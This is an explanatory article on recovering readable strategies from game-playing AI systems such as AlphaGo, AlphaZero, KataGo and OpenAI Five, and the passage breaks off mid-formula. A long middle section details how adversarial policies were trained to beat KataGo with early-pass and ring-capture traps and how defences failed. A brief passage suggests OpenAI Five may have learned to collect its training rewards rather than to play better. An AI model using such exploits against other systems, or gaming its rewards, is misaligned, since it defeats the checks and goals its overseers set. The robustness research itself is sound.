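# Extracting explainable strategies from game-playing AI: Go, chess, Dota 2 and language-model players

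## What it means to extract a strategy from a game-playing system

Computer programs have beaten the best human players at chess since 1997, at Go since 2016 and at the team video game Dota 2 since 2019. The Go and Dota 2 programs, and a newer generation of chess programs, acquired most of their skill by playing against themselves, so nobody wrote down what they learned about the game. Strategy extraction is the attempt to recover it in a form that people can read, check and use. A strategy here is a general account of what a program aims for and when, which people can use to predict what the program will do in new positions.

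The programs themselves supply much less than that. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) shows how AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, chose one move in an informal game against the European champion Fan Hui. It gives the estimated winning percentage after each leading candidate move, the share of the program's effort that went into each, and the principal variation, the sequence of best moves expected from both sides. Fan Hui replied with a different move from the one in that sequence, but said in his commentary after the game that he preferred the predicted move. None of this information explains why that move was better, so he had to work that out himself.

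### How the agents choose

AlphaGo is an agent, a trained program that chooses actions in a game. It has a policy network, which assigns a probability to each legal move on a given board, and a value network, which estimates the chance of winning. Silver and colleagues first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted the human player's move 57.0% of the time. They then improved a copy of this network through self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself, and trained the value network on positions from self-play games.

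Tree search, the explicit examination of possible continuations, joins the two. The search walks down from the current position again and again, and at each step it takes the move with the highest total of

average value found below the move + a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N)

where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N counts the earlier visits to it. The search therefore starts with moves that the policy network rates highly, shifts towards moves that turn out well, and now and then looks at a neglected one. Each walk ends at a new position. AlphaGo scored that position with the value network and with a fast simulated game played to the end, and passed the score back up the tree. When time ran out it played the most visited move.

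AlphaZero, its successor, does without human games. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, a single network gives both the move probabilities **p** and the value v, and it starts from random play. Training minimises

(z − v)² − **π** · log **p**

plus a penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the game and **π** is the share of visits that the search gave each move. The first term pulls the value towards what happened; the other pulls the network's instant preferences towards what the search found after looking ahead. Some of the calculation thus ends up inside the network as judgement, and that is one reason to look for plans there.

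People could read the knowledge in older chess programs directly, and they lost this when programs began to learn their own. In 2017, when AlphaZero beat it without losing any of 100 games, Stockfish scored a position by adding up weighted features that experts had written by hand, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Anyone can open that code and see how much king safety counts. For Go, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found successful heuristics, and programs had to learn the knowledge from game records or self-play.

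Researchers outside DeepMind mostly work with open counterparts to its systems. Leela Zero, a replication for Go, ran for years on an online distributed network of machines, and Leela Chess Zero is the equivalent for chess. David Wu built another Go system, KataGo. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that it passed Facebook's ELF OpenGo, a strong earlier replication, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Part of the saving came from training the network to predict extra things, including the final score and the eventual owner of every point on the board. KataGo also receives some Go knowledge as input, including a map of the stones that a ladder (a running capture across the board) would take. Finding ladders in its network is therefore little evidence that it discovered the concept through training.

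OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five fight over a map that each side sees only in part. A game takes about 20,000 decisions, compared with roughly 80 moves in chess. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the agent as a recurrent network, one that carries a memory from step to step, with about 159 million parameters. Five copies of the network control the five heroes, and each copy draws its next action directly from the policy without a tree search, so there is no principal variation to read. Some of the apparent strategy also came from the engineers, who scripted the order in which heroes buy items and rewarded the agent for intermediate gains such as collecting resources.

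| Agent | Game | Source of its skill | How it picks an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Go | Human games, then self-play | Separate policy and value networks, tree search |
| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi, Go | Self-play only | One network with two outputs, tree search |
| Leela Zero, Leela Chess Zero | Go; chess | Self-play | As AlphaZero |
| KataGo | Go | Self-play, with some Go-specific inputs and training targets | As AlphaZero |
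| OpenAI Five | Dota 2, with 17 of 117 heroes | Self-play with hand-chosen rewards | Recurrent network, no search |

Explaining an agent that uses search first requires choosing whether to explain the network alone or the network and the search together. Most methods that look inside an agent study the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes one position. But the network is a weaker player without search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate that the strongest KataGo network of that time was about as strong as a top-100 European player without search, and much stronger than any human with 4,096 search steps a move. A correct account of the activations may therefore still leave out what the search added. Reading through the search instead is impractical because it covers so many positions. AlphaZero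 examined 80,000 chess positions a second in its match with Stockfish, so at a minute a move it could examine nearly five million positions before choosing a single move.

### Four things that people call an explanation

One position shows how they differ. The AlphaZero team published a game against Stockfish in which AlphaZero had White. After six moves, both kings had castled on the same side, and White's bishop on g2 faced Black's bishop on b7 along the long diagonal, with White's knight on f3 between them. AlphaZero then pushed a pawn to d5, where Black could take it. The game went 7.d5 exd5 8.Nh4 c6 9.cxd5 Nxd5 10.Nf5, and White was a pawn down.

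When a player asks a chess engine "why 7.d5?", the engine gives *a move with its evaluation*, which consists of 7.d5, an expected score and a principal variation (the line of play it expects to follow). The player can use this to choose a move in the current position, but not to work out what to do in a slightly different one.

A *concept* is a property of positions or plans that matters for good play. The relevant concept after 8.Nh4 is the pin. With the knight gone from f3, White's bishop attacks the black pawn on d5, and if that pawn captures on c4, Black loses the bishop behind it. King safety may also be relevant, since a knight on f5 stands very close to Black's king. Concepts help a player see what matters in a position, but they are not yet enough to decide what to do about it.

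A *plan* is a series of steps with a purpose, and it ends when the position changes. White's plan would be to give up the pawn, clear the diagonal, bring the knight through h4 to f5, and attack the g7 pawn in front of the king.

The *strategy* might be that AlphaZero gives up a pawn whenever its pieces gain lasting activity near the enemy king. If that is true, it helps predict AlphaZero's play in thousands of other positions, including ones where it should keep the pawn.

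This explanation may not be true, because only the move and its evaluation come from AlphaZero. The pin is a fact about the board that AlphaZero may or may not have used, and the plan and the strategy are the kind of interpretation a chess annotator would write. The same ten moves fit equally well with another explanation, in which AlphaZero has no general tendency to make sacrifices and its search happened to find a line that worked. Both explanations account for 7.d5 but imply different play in other positions, so more commentary on this one game can't show which is right.

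### Four tests of an extracted strategy

An extracted strategy should predict the agent's choices in positions that weren't used to form it. Those choices must not be obvious, because any decent player can predict a forced recapture. The prediction must also come from an account a person can follow. AlphaGo's policy network predicted expert human moves with 57.0% accuracy, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system, but it doesn't explain how experts think. A second copy of AlphaZero would predict AlphaZero's moves even more accurately, also without explaining them.

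**One test of an explanation is whether changing the supposed cause inside the network changes the move.** Researchers usually look for a concept by training a probe, a small model that predicts the concept from the network's activations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) did this for many human chess concepts in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, and they state that their method measures correlation "and not causation in any forms". A network could compute something that tracks king safety without using it to choose 7.d5. To test for causation, researchers can change the activations to represent a safer black king and see whether the agent still offers the pawn. If the move changes, king safety contributed to the choice, provided the edit did not damage the network's play in general. If the move stays the same, the result is less clear, because the researchers may have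 altered the wrong activations. This test comes closest to showing whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects the model's actual computation and not "some alternative rationalisation", as McGrath and colleagues require. Faithfulness is harder to check in language-model players, which can produce a fluent reason for any move.

One test of an extracted strategy is whether a person who learns it plays better. This rules out accounts that are accurate but useless, such as a weighted sum of thousands of features that no one could keep in mind while playing. Researchers have applied this test to new concepts drawn from AlphaZero by teaching them to grandmasters. However, a made-up principle that happens to recommend good moves will help a student just as much as the agent's real one, so better play shows that the lesson was useful, but not that the agent used it to choose its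 moves.

**It holds outside ordinary play.** A strategy inferred from a system's normal games may not hold in unusual ones, and KataGo is the best example. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of KataGo's own training computation. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% even when KataGo searched ten million positions a move. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by luring it into letting a large ring-shaped group of stones die. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help, and further training against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness. Anyone who had studied KataGo's normal games would reasonably have concluded that it protects its large groups. These results are from 2022 and 2023 and concern the networks of that time, but *Updates and a New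 Run*, a Jane Street post on a KataGo training run, more broadly names large fights and unusual shapes as weak points of modern Go programs.

OpenAI similarly tested its own agent. After OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, OpenAI let the public play against it for four days in April 2019 to see whether inventive or odd play would break it. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it, 42 times in all. Berner and colleagues add that humans abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some of them before play had properly begun. The record is impressive even without those games. But it measures the agent's robustness, and an agent can be robust even if no one can predict what it will do next.

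### Why people want this

Extracting a strategy appeals to Go players because the best programs play far better than they do. In *go lives*, an interview that Lantz published, the interviewee doubts that Ke Jie could have won a single game of his 2017 match against AlphaGo. Daniel Filan (2021), writing about AI safety, stated the aim more sharply in *Challenge*, where he asked readers to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go. He thought people were trying to build human-level AI out of neural networks whose computation they basically do not understand, and he wanted a concrete place to begin. He chose Go because understanding a Go program requires understanding planning, which involves more than recognizing visual patterns.

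Filan's conditions are strict. The knowledge must cover everything the program knows, and it must apply to the current best program or to one whose Elo rating (a number for playing strength, used to calculate the expected score between two players) is statistically hard to distinguish from it. Understanding therefore has to keep pace with development. Understanding any program that was the best at some point after the post earns a "silver medal". Someone who succeeded could say how the program would respond to mimic Go, where the opponent copies its moves, without running it. They could also write a new program that plays just like it without copying its numerical parameters.

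Several readers thought this challenge was impossible or not yet well defined. Part of what a Go program knows might be a sum over 20,000 features whose weights have no shorter description, in which case there would be nothing to understand beyond the weights. A chess endgame table is a purer case of the same problem. It lists the result of every position with few pieces, and it is unclear what understanding it would mean beyond knowing how to construct it. Filan conceded that success would take a massive heroic effort and that finding a satisfactory definition of "know" was part of his goal. The most usable suggestion in the discussion was to ask whether someone could compress the program's knowledge into a one-year course for professionals. This drops the requirement to know "everything" and brings the challenge close to the test of whether people play better.

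A related idea, "microscope AI", gives extraction a larger purpose. Evan Hubinger (2019) describes it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which sets out the thinking of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Developers would train a model to predict some body of data, examine it to find out what it had learned, and let people act on the findings, while the model itself never acts in the world. Hubinger gives the example of Google Translate, which people could study for the linguistic knowledge it contains instead of asking it for translations. Olah was not optimistic that such systems could compete with agents that act directly, and he put more hope in using interpretability to catch faults before deployment.

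Game-playing agents fit the scheme imperfectly, since they learn by acting. When asked about this under the post, Olah said that agents trained by reinforcement carry a wider range of accident risks than models trained only to predict. In a board game that danger is slight, and anyone who thinks they have learned something from the network can test it by playing, which few other subjects allow. Olah expected the concepts inside networks to become crisper as the networks approach human ability, and to stay crisp but turn "quite alien" beyond it. When a reader asked where a self-taught Go program would fall in this progression, he said it must have abstractions that human players lack and that he hoped people could still learn them with effort, though he called his answer wild speculation.

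## Learning from the games the systems play

The oldest way to recover a program's strategy needs only its game records. Strong players collect the games, mark the moves an expert would not have made, and propose a principle that explains them. They then check whether the program follows the principle in other positions where it applies. Professionals have always studied stronger opponents this way, but with a program they can also set up any position and see what it plays, as often as they like.

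That last step is easy to do badly. Suppose the principle is that a pawn is worth giving up for an open diagonal towards the enemy king. If the engine gives up the pawn in eight of ten positions with an open diagonal, this means little until someone has tried ten similar positions without one. A proper check uses pairs of positions that differ only in the diagonal, and the annotator writes down the prediction before running the engine. Commentary on famous games seldom uses such pairs or records predictions in advance.

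### Move 37 and the corner openings

AlphaGo's best-known move was move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone on the side nearer the centre. Lee's white stone was on the fourth line from the edge, so AlphaGo's black stone went on the fifth. Players had long considered this a bad exchange for Black, because White gets solid territory along the fourth line and Black gets only influence in the centre. Lee took about twelve minutes to reply and lost the game. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo's policy network had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000.

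The reason for the move is much less certain. Commentators wrote that AlphaGo valued the centre more than people do, and that the stone worked with others across the board. The only evidence from inside the program is the move's low probability, which implies that the search overrode a network trained on human moves but doesn't show why.

Corner openings provide firmer evidence because the same positions recur in many games. Around New Year 2017, Master, a stronger version of AlphaGo, won 60 online games against leading professionals. In some games it invaded a corner very early, on the 3-3 point beneath an opposing stone. Teachers had warned against this for decades because the invader gets a small corner while the opponent builds a wall facing the centre. Master also left out a customary exchange of moves on the second line that strengthened the wall. Professionals soon copied the invasion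 and inferred that people had overrated the wall. Anyone with a Go engine can test this by adding or removing the distant stones that would work with the wall and checking whether the engine still rates the invasion highly.

### AlphaGo Teach and the win rate

In December 2017 DeepMind released AlphaGo Teach, an online tool that shows how AlphaGo evaluates Go openings, with an estimated winning percentage for each move. SiliconANGLE's *Learn Go tips from Google DeepMind’s champion AI, AlphaGo* (2017) describes it as an analysis of the 6,000 most popular opening sequences from 231,000 human games, together with 75 games that AlphaGo played against people. Yicai Global's *DeepMind Unveils AlphaGo Teach to Inspire Players to Explore Ancient Game* quotes Fan Hui as saying that the tool contains more than 20,000 corner sequences and over 370,000 moves.

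Go players soon asked what these percentages meant. A poster in the forum thread *AlphaGo Teach discussion (Go Tool from DeepMind)* quoted DeepMind's explanation that each one came from a separate search of 10 million simulations. In *Let's study AlphaGo's opening book*, a thread started by lightvector (2017), Bill Spight objected that it was unclear what a 2% difference meant. Another player answered that, as he understood it, DeepMind had let AlphaGo think for ten minutes about each position, much longer than in its match with Ke Jie.

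A longer search makes the win percentage steadier, but it remains a poor guide for a student because it estimates how often AlphaGo would win if it played both sides from there. One move may score two percentage points more than another only because of a difficult follow-up thirty moves later that a student would never find. The scale is also hard to read because all of Black's first moves score below 50%. A poster in the *AlphaGo Teach discussion (Go Tool from DeepMind)* thread found this consistent with a reported 45% win rate for Black when AlphaGo played itself. A move at 46% may therefore be sound.

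SiliconANGLE noticed that AlphaGo sometimes chose a move with a lower win rate than another. This can happen because AlphaGo plays the move its search visited most, which need not have the highest average win rate. AlphaGo Teach is very useful for the first step of the procedure, the comparison with human habit, but players had to work out the principles themselves.

### AlphaZero's sacrifices and rook's pawns

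In chess, the most thorough study of this kind is the 2019 book *Game Changer*, in which grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan describe several recurring themes in AlphaZero's games. AlphaZero often gave up a pawn or more without winning it back soon, and its pieces stayed active for a long time afterwards. It also tended to push the pawn on the edge of the board towards the opponent's castled king, often as far as the sixth rank, where the pawn permanently takes squares away from the king.

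Both habits are visible on the board, but the usual explanation, that AlphaZero values activity and king safety above material, is an inference. "Sacrifice" is a human term that assumes a pawn has a fixed value and that a player who gives one up must want something in return. AlphaZero learned from the results of games, without fixed piece values.

The choice of games matters too. In 2017 DeepMind published ten of AlphaZero's hundred games against Stockfish, all of them wins for AlphaZero. Anyone who judged its style from those ten would have seen sacrifices that worked, but none of the many draws. To find out whether AlphaZero sacrifices more than a strong human or a conventional engine, a researcher has to count every position where a sacrifice was possible, including those where AlphaZero didn't make one.

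### OpenAI Five's spending and sharing

OpenAI Five played the Dota 2 world champions, OG, in San Francisco on 13 April 2019 and won both games. Its use of buybacks surprised spectators. When a hero dies, its player can wait for it to return or pay gold to bring it back at once. Human teams usually save that gold for late in the game, when the waits are long and a missing hero can decide the result. OpenAI Five bought heroes back early, when the wait was still short.

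OpenAI's Dota 2 agent also shared resources differently from human teams, which give most of the gold and experience to a few "core" heroes, who become powerful later, and leave little for "support" heroes. In June 2018, OpenAI reported that its agent gave support heroes a lot of both early on. According to OpenAI, this made the team's damage peak sooner, so it could press its advantage and finish quickly.

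That may well be right, but the training rewards suggest more mundane explanations. Berner and colleagues gave each hero a reward made from its own earnings and the team's average:

reward of hero *i* = (1 − τ) × its own earnings + τ × the team's average

They called τ "team spirit" and raised it during training. At τ = 1, a hero gets the same reward whether it takes gold for itself or leaves it to a support hero. The scheme also rewarded heroes for earning gold without penalizing them for spending it, which may have encouraged buybacks. We cannot tell from the game records alone whether the agent found a better way to play Dota 2 or only a good way to collect these rewards. Training a second agent with different rewards and comparing the two agents' habits would help. Another approach is to study the memory that the network carries from step to step, which a later section covers.

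### What happened to professional play

If professionals learned something from these programs, it should show in their games. Lee Sedol said that AlphaGo's moves had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, looked for a change across the whole profession. They took 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game, and had KataGo judge every one. Their measure of quality was

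100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

so a move as good as KataGo's own scores 100%. Comparing years while allowing for differences between players, they found that quality had been fairly flat for 66 years and then rose clearly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017.

One measure of novelty is the first move in a game that produces a sequence absent from all earlier games in the records. This move tends to come later each year because the number of known sequences keeps growing. After 2016 it suddenly came earlier, which means that players were departing from known sequences sooner.

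Their regression relates the two measures. Before AlphaGo, a novel move scored 0.61 percentage points lower than a familiar one. Afterwards, familiar moves scored 0.60 points higher than before and novel moves 1.11 points higher, which left novel moves about 0.09 points behind. The gains are small for one move, but each player makes thirty of the first sixty moves, so if the gains simply add up, they total about 18 points of win rate.

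The study gives better evidence that AI can improve human decisions than that it does so by increasing novelty. Each game has one novel move by this definition, so nearly all of the total improvement must come from the other moves. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

They did more to find out whether players had only memorised the computer's moves, and ran several tests:

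- About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice. The remaining 60% also got better after 2016.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Quality still rose for moves 21 to 50.
- When an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred sequence, a memorised line no longer helped. The replies to such departures improved too.
- The researchers added 600,000 moves from computer games to the records, dated just before AlphaGo's arrival, so that copied sequences would stop counting as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

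These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they are less successful at ruling out partial copying. A professional may have memorised KataGo's second choice or another program's top choice, and the first test would count that move as the player's own. Players can also use a memorised corner pattern in a new whole-board position. Finally, all the evaluations came from KataGo, and by the end of the period many professionals were training with it or very similar programs. Some of the rise may therefore reflect agreement with KataGo's preferences.

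*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) studies a skill that is harder to memorise. It measures the "tension" of a position with KataGo's ownership map, which predicts who will end up owning each point. The method places a trial stone, recomputes the map and records how far the predictions shift. It then builds a network from many such trials and reduces it to one number, λ₁. On games that KataGo played against itself, the tension curve stayed nearly the same whether the base search took 20 steps or 200. The number is therefore stable, but it depends on KataGo, as does the measure of quality used by Shin and colleagues.

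Professionals' improved play doesn't show that they understood why AlphaGo played as it did, because the 3-3 invasion works equally well for a player who misunderstands the wall it gives the opponent.

### The attack on KataGo

The larger weakness of studying games is that they contain only the positions the players steer towards. If a program handles some kind of position badly but neither side ever creates it, the game records won't show the problem. Self-play training has the same gap, because the program plays only against an opponent with its own habits. Wang and colleagues found such a gap in KataGo by training another program to look for it.

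Wang and colleagues gave their attacker, the "adversary", the same kind of network and search as KataGo, with two changes. First, it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Second, its search used KataGo's own policy network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could query that network on any position but had no access to its weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program, so they started it against early versions of KataGo without search, and moved to later versions and deeper search as it began to win.

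The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It took one corner and scattered a few stones over the rest of the board. KataGo, which seemed far ahead, passed, and the adversary passed as well, which ended the game. Under the computer rules KataGo was using, the scattered stones were not removed, so KataGo got no points for the territory around them. On average, KataGo predicted that it would win by 134 points when it was one pass away from losing by 86. Either a little search or a rule against passing too early was enough to avoid the trick.

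Wang and colleagues added that rule and trained a second adversary, which searched only 600 positions a move. It won all 1,048 test games when KataGo played without search. It still won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, a superhuman setting, and 82% of 50 games when KataGo searched a million.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, studied how the method works. The adversary first builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones. Over the next hundred or more moves, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% during this process, and often lowers the estimate only one move before the ring dies. Until late in the process, KataGo could save the stones with a move that someone who has played for a few months might find.

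The adversary's early wins against weak versions of KataGo showed no consistent strategy that a person could understand. At around 220 million training steps it was trapping large groups of various shapes, and after 270 million it mostly used rings. Later it learned to set the trap further ahead. When KataGo searched 1,600 positions a move, its last chance to avoid the capture came about six moves before it happened, compared with about eight when KataGo searched ten million. Deeper search therefore helps, but the adversary can partly adjust. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion search steps in each of five lost positions, and it still chose a losing move every time.

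They also ran a paired test, which commentary usually lacks. In a position with a ring, they changed the colour of one stone so that the ring was broken. This changed the score by a point at most and left the best moves and the fate of every group the same, but KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. Inside the network, two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26 (a channel is a board-sized grid of activations) differed strongly between the two positions. These channels no longer stood out when the ring was already broken in both positions. This is good evidence that the ring shape itself causes the misjudgement, though the channels may only pass on an error that arises earlier.

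### A strategy that a person could use

Pelrine then used the method himself, with no computer help. The Financial Times, which reported his wins, placed him one level below the top amateur rank. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest program available on the KGS Go server, and beat it even after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would practically never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 search steps a move. Mezha.Media quotes him as saying the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

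In his strategy, the player builds an inside group, lets the program surround it, and then surrounds the program's ring. The player must secure the capture before the program defends, while holding enough of the rest of the board that the capture wins the game.

This strategy was extracted from a trained agent, and it is one of the clearest successes of the old procedure. Pelrine read the adversary's game records and put its plan into words, and the plan worked in positions the adversary had never reached. It also transferred to other Go programs better than the adversary did. The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, because it was predicting KataGo's replies and these programs replied differently. People using the written plan have beaten both, as well as FineArt and Sai. Some of this success is due to Pelrine's own skill, since the adversary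 reached only about 17 kyu, roughly a beginner's level, in over 2,300 public games.

Extraction was much easier here than with AlphaGo because the adversary repeats one plan in almost every game, and the plan's success depends on a mistake that a human can see, so nobody had to work out a fine balance of advantages. But the account doesn't explain why KataGo misjudges rings. David Wu suggested that the network learns to judge whether a group is alive from local patterns, and that this method fails when the group closes into a large loop.

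### Attempts to close the gap

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that searched only 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against these new networks. Using a slightly different ring, it again won games, 47% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move and 17.5% when it searched 100,000.

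*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. The first was Wu's, after it had run for longer and with more positions. The second alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, and in the defence rounds KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Each defence did well against the attacks it had already faced, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

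| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's wins | Search steps a move by the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 42% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Long ring, many stones open to capture | 81% | 512 |
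| Vision transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences had some effect. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the win rate of the first attack in the table fell to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. At 4,096 search steps, the attack with many capturable stones won only 4% of games, while the original adversary had beaten the undefended KataGo almost every time at that setting. Against the program from the nine rounds, the attack using a ring around a small group needed 26% as much computation as the program's own training, and the long-ring attack needed under 5%.

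The "gift" was a new kind of attack. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and a dead enemy group comes back to life. KataGo's input includes which moves this rule forbids, so the information was available. The other attacks in the table all use rings. People find them nearly the same problem and about equally easy to defend against, but training the networks on one version gave little protection against the next.

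Readers of the original result disagreed about it, and a comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* set out two possibilities. KataGo might almost have the right concept, with a bug or two that more training would remove, or it might have so many errors that a new attack always turns up. The results of Tseng and colleagues favour the second, at least for networks trained like KataGo, because nine rounds of attack and defence did not exhaust even the attacks that rely on rings. The results do not prove that new attacks will always turn up. The attack phase took 18 times as much computation as the defence phase, so the defenders saw only a small number of distinct attacks, and Tseng and colleagues think that training on a much larger collection might remove the weakness.

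The transformer's losses also weaken Wu's explanation that the convolutional design is to blame. The transformer lacks that design but lost in the same way. It even lost 2.5% of its games against the original adversary, which had trained only on KataGo. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, but they did not test this by training an agent with another method.

### When the public played OpenAI Five

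Dota 2 players found a similar weakness without training an adversary. OpenAI's earlier bot, which played one against one, beat leading professionals in August 2017, but other players then found ways to beat it. One was to draw away the bot's waves of computer-controlled soldiers as they appeared and lead them around the map. The soldiers never reached the fight, and the bot's tower eventually fell. As with the ring in Go, a strong human opponent would have dealt with this easily, and the bot's wins against professionals had not revealed the weakness.

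OpenAI Five held up much better during its four days of public games in April 2019. Of its 42 losses, only 13 were to a team that had already beaten it. A simple strategy like Pelrine's would have led to far more losses, because players could watch one another's games and copy what worked.

OpenAI Five's four days of games against only human opponents are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear, because people also failed to find KataGo's weakness. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its ring weakness before their adversary found it in 2022. OpenAI has not released OpenAI Five's network, so outside researchers cannot train an adversary against it.

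## Testing a network for concepts people already use

Game records show AlphaZero attacking the enemy king, but not whether its network represents king safety. Someone with access to the network's internals can check this with a probe, a small model that predicts a concept from the network's activations. If a very simple probe succeeds, the network already does most of the computation for king safety, or for something closely correlated with it.

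### How to run a probe

1. Choose a concept that a program can compute or a person can label. "The side to move has both its bishops" is a yes-or-no concept, while king safety is a score.
2. Collect positions and record the concept's value in each. For yes-or-no concepts, use equal numbers of both answers, so that guessing scores 50%.
3. Run the network on every position and save the activations after each layer. Repeat this with copies of the network from different stages of its training.
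4. Fit a separate linear probe for each concept, layer and training stage. The network itself stays unchanged.
5. Score each probe on positions that it has not seen.
6. Fit the same kind of probe to the raw board and to the network before any training, and compare the scores.

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero using positions from 100,000 human games, although it was trained without human games. They used the same positions throughout, so any change in a probe's score had to come from the network. No such archive of human games exists for small chess variants, so *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) generated its positions by having saved versions of its agents play one another.

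A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For a concept with a numerical value, training looks for the weights **w** and the constant b that minimise

(1/N) Σₙ (**w** · **z**ₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

where N is the number of positions, **z**ₙ holds the activations for position n, and cₙ is the concept's true value there. The first term is the average squared error. The second, the regularisation, charges for every weight that is not zero, so the probe has to manage with few activations. AlphaZero's chess network has 16,384 activations after each of its 20 layers, and without this charge a probe could fit accidents in the data. Researchers choose λ by trying several values on a separate set of positions. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe passes its sum through σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns it into a number between 0 and 1.

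McGrath and colleagues score a probe's predictions of numerical concepts with r², which is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if the probe always predicts the average. For yes-or-no concepts they use 2 × accuracy − 1, so guessing also scores 0.

The probe has to be simple because all these concepts are facts about the board, and a powerful enough probe could compute any of them from the raw position alone. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the network's activations, so its success depends on how much of the computation the network has already done.

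The following accuracies are invented, to show why the baselines matter:

| Concept (invented figures) | Raw board | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side to move has both bishops | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| Side to move has connected rooks | 60% | 78% | 80% |
| Opponent threatens mate in one | 58% | 61% | 84% |

Only the mate threat gives good evidence of learning. On the 0-to-1 scale, its score rises from 0.22 in the untrained network to 0.68 after training. Bishops have the highest score in the last column, but the probe does just as well from the raw board, because bishops can be counted by adding up squares. For rooks, the probe scores 20 points higher on the trained network than on the raw board, but an untrained network gets 18 of those points, because its random layers combine squares in many ways and some combinations happen to help.

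McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes to random labels. These scored zero everywhere, so the probes were not simply flexible enough to fit anything.

### When and where chess concepts appear in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues tested 93 scores from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function, including mobility, threats and king safety. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as forks, pins and passed pawns.

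For many concepts, probes did poorly on the raw board and on the untrained network. The probes' scores stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. In the trained network, they rose from layer to layer until about the tenth, then levelled off. From 64,000 steps onwards, probes at layer 10 predicted Stockfish's total score for a position, which combines all its other terms, with an r² above 0.75. A second training run gave similar results.

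Some concepts behaved differently. The score for "the opponent threatens mate in one" kept rising through the later layers. Detecting such a threat requires considering a move the opponent hasn't played yet, so the network does some looking ahead before the tree search begins. Stockfish's evaluations of threats and material imbalance were easiest to read in early layers and much harder to read soon after. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses this information and then discards it, or converts it to a form that a linear probe can't read. Several pawn concepts were hard to read in any layer. There are usually more pawns than other pieces, so a probe restricted to few activations may miss these concepts even if the network represents them.

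Some of the probes' errors apparently arose because the network had computed something that the label left out. Among the worst errors in predicting Stockfish's total score, McGrath and colleagues found 12 positions where the probe rated White's chances much higher than Stockfish did. White could take Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish's formula can leave this out because its search plays out the capture before scoring the position. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

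Finding a concept in the activations doesn't show how it relates to the agent's judgement. McGrath and colleagues therefore left the activations aside and tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimate v from human concepts alone:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

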